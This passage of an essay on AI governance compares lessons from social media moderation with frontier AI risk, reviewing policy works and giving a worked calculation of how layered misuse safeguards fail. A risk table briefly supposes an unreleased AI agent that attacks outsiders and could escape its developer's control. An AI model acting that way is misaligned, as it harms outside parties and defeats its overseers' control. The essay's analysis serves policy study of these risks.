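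Carozza and Nossel (2025) focus on outside review in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they are recommending something like their own institution. They want chatbot users to be able to object to a false or harmful answer, get a reply, and reach a person in severe cases. They would use international human rights law to judge the limits on what a chatbot may write, as the Board does with posts. They also point out that the advice of OpenAI's new mental health council was non-binding, and that the council had only one member from outside North America, although people in more than 150 countries could use OpenAI's products.

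They call the labs' content policies "paper-thin", comparing Meta's roughly 80 pages of community standards with just over three pages of rules for its AI and about 1,000 words of policy at OpenAI. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI's much longer Model Spec also governs what ChatGPT writes. The case for independent oversight is stronger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds few outside assessments of whether labs follow their own frameworks for severe risks, and no standard audits. But the Oversight Board reviews only a tiny sample of Meta's decisions, after they are made, whereas a reviewer of a dangerous model would have to see it before release and be able to block the release.

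Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compares 21 features of generative AI and social media. The two share 12 of them, including recording what users do and learning their preferences. The other nine differ. For example, a chatbot talks with one user instead of connecting users to each other, and its developer usually moderates an answer before anyone sees it, while a platform usually moderates a post after it appears. Appel concludes that, for regulation, these are mostly differences of degree.

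Appel's comparison of AI with social media platforms is reasonable for content moderation, which is her subject. But she took many of the features in her table from an account of how people talk face to face, so the table covers ways of communicating and has no row for whether a product can carry out a cyberattack. Appel acknowledges that some people consider AI's destructive potential far greater, and one difference of that kind could matter more than twelve similarities. Her practical advice is still good. She notes that researchers who studied the platforms struggled to keep their access to data, and recommends lasting access, permission to publish and legal protection. This advice would have been useful to OpenAI in 2019, when researchers it had turned away built their own copies of GPT-2.

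In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) treats generative AI as the next step after search engines and social media, "rather than a revolution". He fears that talk of a revolution will lead lawmakers to manage measurable risks and ignore the slower damage to public debate, as they did with the platforms for decades. He therefore prefers the Digital Services Act to the risk-based AI Act for addressing that damage. But he also writes that risk-based rules are good at preventing crises in areas like national security and public health, so even his strong case for continuity leaves the gravest dangers to a different kind of law.

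In *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan*, Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer (2025) discuss a less obvious lesson from a failure at Meta, where Iyer had counted rule violations. The company could get its figures for hate speech quite low, partly because it had written the definition, but users still reported harm from posts that broke no rule. For example, a true story about a crime can stir up hatred of the criminal's whole ethnic group, and a comment like "nice sweater" can be bullying. Iyer came to prefer asking users what had happened to them and designing products to make abuse harder, for instance by limiting how many people a new account can contact.

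Labs can make the same mistake with capability thresholds, since a model can pass every test its developer wrote and still be dangerous in a way the developer didn't test for. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks when the company built Mythos. Iyer's remedy carries over less well, because nobody can survey the victims of a catastrophe that a lab is trying to prevent.

### Does the comparison distract from severe risks?

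Some people who worry that AI could cause human extinction think other concerns have obscured theirs. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how this happened with the term "AI safety". The term came into use around 2015, in the writer's view to make worries about extinction respectable by grouping them with problems like self-driving car crashes. Early safety work on language models then paid a lot of attention to racial and gender bias, which made it easier for the Trump administration and parts of the industry to treat all of AI safety as "wokeness". The writer is unsure how well that has worked.

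If a chatbot uses the same polite words to refuse a request for an erotic story and a question about growing a pathogen, users may take both refusals for prudishness. But the many people who try to get around the ban on erotica also show a lab how weak its safeguards are while little is at stake.

*AI & Child Safety* warns legislators against repeating what they did with social media, where stories about harmed children led to narrow fixes such as age limits. Teenagers get around these limits, and a company that has complied can blame the child or the parents when something goes wrong. Worse, a narrow law may use up the public anger that could have produced rules for frontier AI.

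Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, however, argues that efforts on child safety and frontier risks can help each other. An early version of a Californian child-safety bill would have required audits of AI models, and auditors who can test a model for harm to children could also test whether it helps with weapons. Legislators weakened the bill and Governor Newsom then vetoed it, so the idea went untested. The Senate's 2025 vote against blocking state AI laws is better evidence that anger over harm to children can help address severe risks. The vote followed Marsha Blackburn's appeal to children's safety and left California free to pass its frontier law.

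A focus on severe risks can also draw attention away from other harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the labs' frameworks for severe risks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and on sexual images made without consent. David Sullivan, who runs an industry group for trust and safety, told Frazier that talking about models is "a distraction" and that people should talk about the products built with them. The break-ins of 2026 weaken his argument, because the models responsible were not yet products. He is more convincing about how labs are organised. They tend to have separate teams for catastrophic risk, for bias and accountability, and for trust and safety, and he doesn't think these teams talk to each other.

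*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends learning from industries that already manage catastrophic risks, and the Frontier Model Forum has named aviation and nuclear energy. Those industries set numerical limits on acceptable risk, which the labs' frameworks typically do not. But nuclear engineers know little about what a lonely teenager will type to a chatbot, so labs that face both kinds of problem also need to learn from the experience of social media platforms.

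### Did the backlash teach the wrong lessons?

The senators who questioned Altman in 2023 wanted to regulate AI early because Congress had been late to regulate social media. *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls this a "false equivalency" because it assumes that early rules would have made the internet better, even though some people wanted platforms to remove more posts and others wanted them to remove fewer. Congress still can't agree on a national privacy law. Rules can also backfire, as when a measure against online sex trafficking put sex workers in danger. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more broadly against reflexively writing new laws for each new technology, a habit it traces to the printing press.

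ITIF is probably right that nobody could have written a good social media law twenty years ago. But it proposes waiting to see what AI does to society and then regulating specific harms. That works only if society can withstand the first few harms, which it usually can with misleading advertisements but may not with an engineered pathogen.

Other critics think people misunderstood the events of 2016. Williams, in *Misinformation is the symptom, not the disease*, describes a panic about misinformation since Brexit and Trump's first victory, and argues that false beliefs often result from deeper troubles in society. *Don't Panic Yet* collects evidence that large numbers of people are hard to persuade. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. One campaign showed 1.7 million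 persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements over eight months, with minimal impact. Yet in a large survey, 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information.

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* that alarm about AI's effect on elections can itself do harm. It draws attention away from fake nude images meant to drive women out of public life, and from older threats to elections such as purges of voter rolls. It can encourage governments to restrict speech. It may also lead voters to doubt an honest result because they assume that AI fooled everyone else. They concede that overreacting to AI's risks may still do less harm in the long run than underreacting.

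The evidence from recent elections mostly supports these critics, and OpenAI's cap on the length of GPT-3's texts is an example of a lab preparing for the wrong danger. But the critics' evidence is a poor guide to whether fears about hacking or weapons are also exaggerated. Propagandists mainly lack a receptive audience, while someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers may lack the skill, which a model can supply.

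### Five questions to ask about a harm

Much of this disagreement arises because people have different harms in mind. Carozza and Nossel write mainly about chatbots that defame people or encourage self-harm, while people worried about extinction are thinking of an event that might happen only once. It makes more sense to judge each harm separately, by asking five questions about it:

- Is it many small events or one large one?
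- Can the provider see it?
- Can anyone undo it?
- Does the provider control access to the model?
- Does it come from users, the model or the company?

| Harm | Size | Visible to the provider? | Reversible? | Access controlled? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam written with a hosted chatbot | Many small events | The writing, but not the sending | Mostly | Yes | Users |
| A chatbot that feeds users' delusions | Many events, a few fatal | Yes, if it looks | Not always | Yes | Model and company |
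| Hacking through a hosted AI agent | Fewer events, some large | Much of it | Partly | Yes | Users |
| A biological weapon made with an open model's help | One is enough | No | No | Not after release | Users, and the company's decision to publish |
| An unreleased agent that attacks outsiders | Few so far, possibly large | If it monitors its own tests | Partly | Until the agent escapes | Model and company |

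The platforms' experience is most useful for harms like spam, because moderators can learn from mistakes that are small, visible and correctable. Labs already treat large scale and irreversibility as signs of a different kind of risk. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines a catastrophic outcome as one with "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects".

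A company can quickly lose control over who has access to a model. In June 2022 a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from the far-right forum 4chan, to Hugging Face. Gahntz recounts that the company blocked downloads because it found no way to ensure that only researchers used the model. The block did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

The source of a harm determines who has to change. Bans act on users and don't change a company's incentives. *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* gives the example of a chatbot that recommends a product when the user can't easily tell whether it is a good answer or the manufacturer paid for the mention. Iyer told Frazier that the "original sin" of social media was the belief that more use always means more value.

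### The same safeguard against spam and catastrophe

An invented example shows why the size of a harm matters. Suppose a lab's safeguard stops 95% of attempts at misuse. If spammers make 10,000 attempts, 500 succeed. If each success costs its victims $20, the total damage is $10,000, and a safeguard that stopped 97.5% of attempts would halve it.

Now suppose that ten people try to use the model to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 5% chance of getting past the same safeguard. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. The lab could truthfully report a 95% success rate in both cases. To keep the chance of catastrophe below 1%, it would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts.

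The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, that one success is enough, and that nothing else would stop the attacker. The last assumption is the least realistic. Someone with instructions for a weapon still has to get the materials and do the work, and if only one in a hundred could finish it, the 40% would fall to about 0.5%. The attempts may not be independent either. If all ten people used the same trick, they would all succeed or all fail, and the chance of any success would be only 5%. If people learned from each other's failures, the chance would rise again.

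Labs use several safeguards. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* describes three layers, in which a developer screens the request, trains the model to respond well, and checks the answer. If two layers each independently stopped 95% of the attempts that reached them, each attempt would have a 0.25% chance of getting through, and ten attempts would have about a 2.5% chance of producing at least one success. A third such layer would lower the chance for ten attempts to roughly 0.12%.

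In practice, layers tend to fail together, because a request that seems harmless enough to pass the first may pass the second for the same reason. If the second layer stopped only half of the requests that got past the first, the chance of catastrophe would be 22%. More attackers also raise the risk. With two fully independent layers and 100 attempts instead of ten, the chance is again about 22%.

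According to *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, most teams show users an answer while the final check is still running, on the assumption that most answers are fine. This is sensible for insults, which the software can delete a second later, but much less so for a dangerous recipe, which the user may already have copied. An open model may have no working safeguards, since whoever runs it can leave out the filters and train away the refusals.

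### Myanmar

Social media platforms can also cause irreversible harm, so they do not differ neatly from advanced AI in this respect. In Myanmar, people used Facebook to incite violence against the Rohingya, and deleting posts could not undo killings. Appel cites violence in conflict regions as the kind of catastrophe AI companies should learn from. Carozza and Nossel mention Myanmar among the scandals that forced platforms to take safety more seriously.

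The objection is correct, which is why the five questions should be applied to harms instead of industries. Some of the worst harms on social media were permanent, and a lot of AI misuse is no more serious than spam.

An attack with an engineered pathogen may still leave a lab fewer chances to intervene than Facebook had in Myanmar. Hatred there built up over many posts, so Facebook had many chances to notice it and to hire more reviewers who could read the language, and even late action could have protected someone. A lab may have only a single conversation in which to stop a person who asks its model for help with a pathogen, or no chance if the model is running on that person's own computer.

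The case also exposes a weakness in the five questions. A Facebook manager who applied them to a single hateful post in Burmese would probably have answered that the harm was small, visible and easy to remove. Even if the manager was right about that post, they would have badly misjudged what thousands of such posts could lead to.
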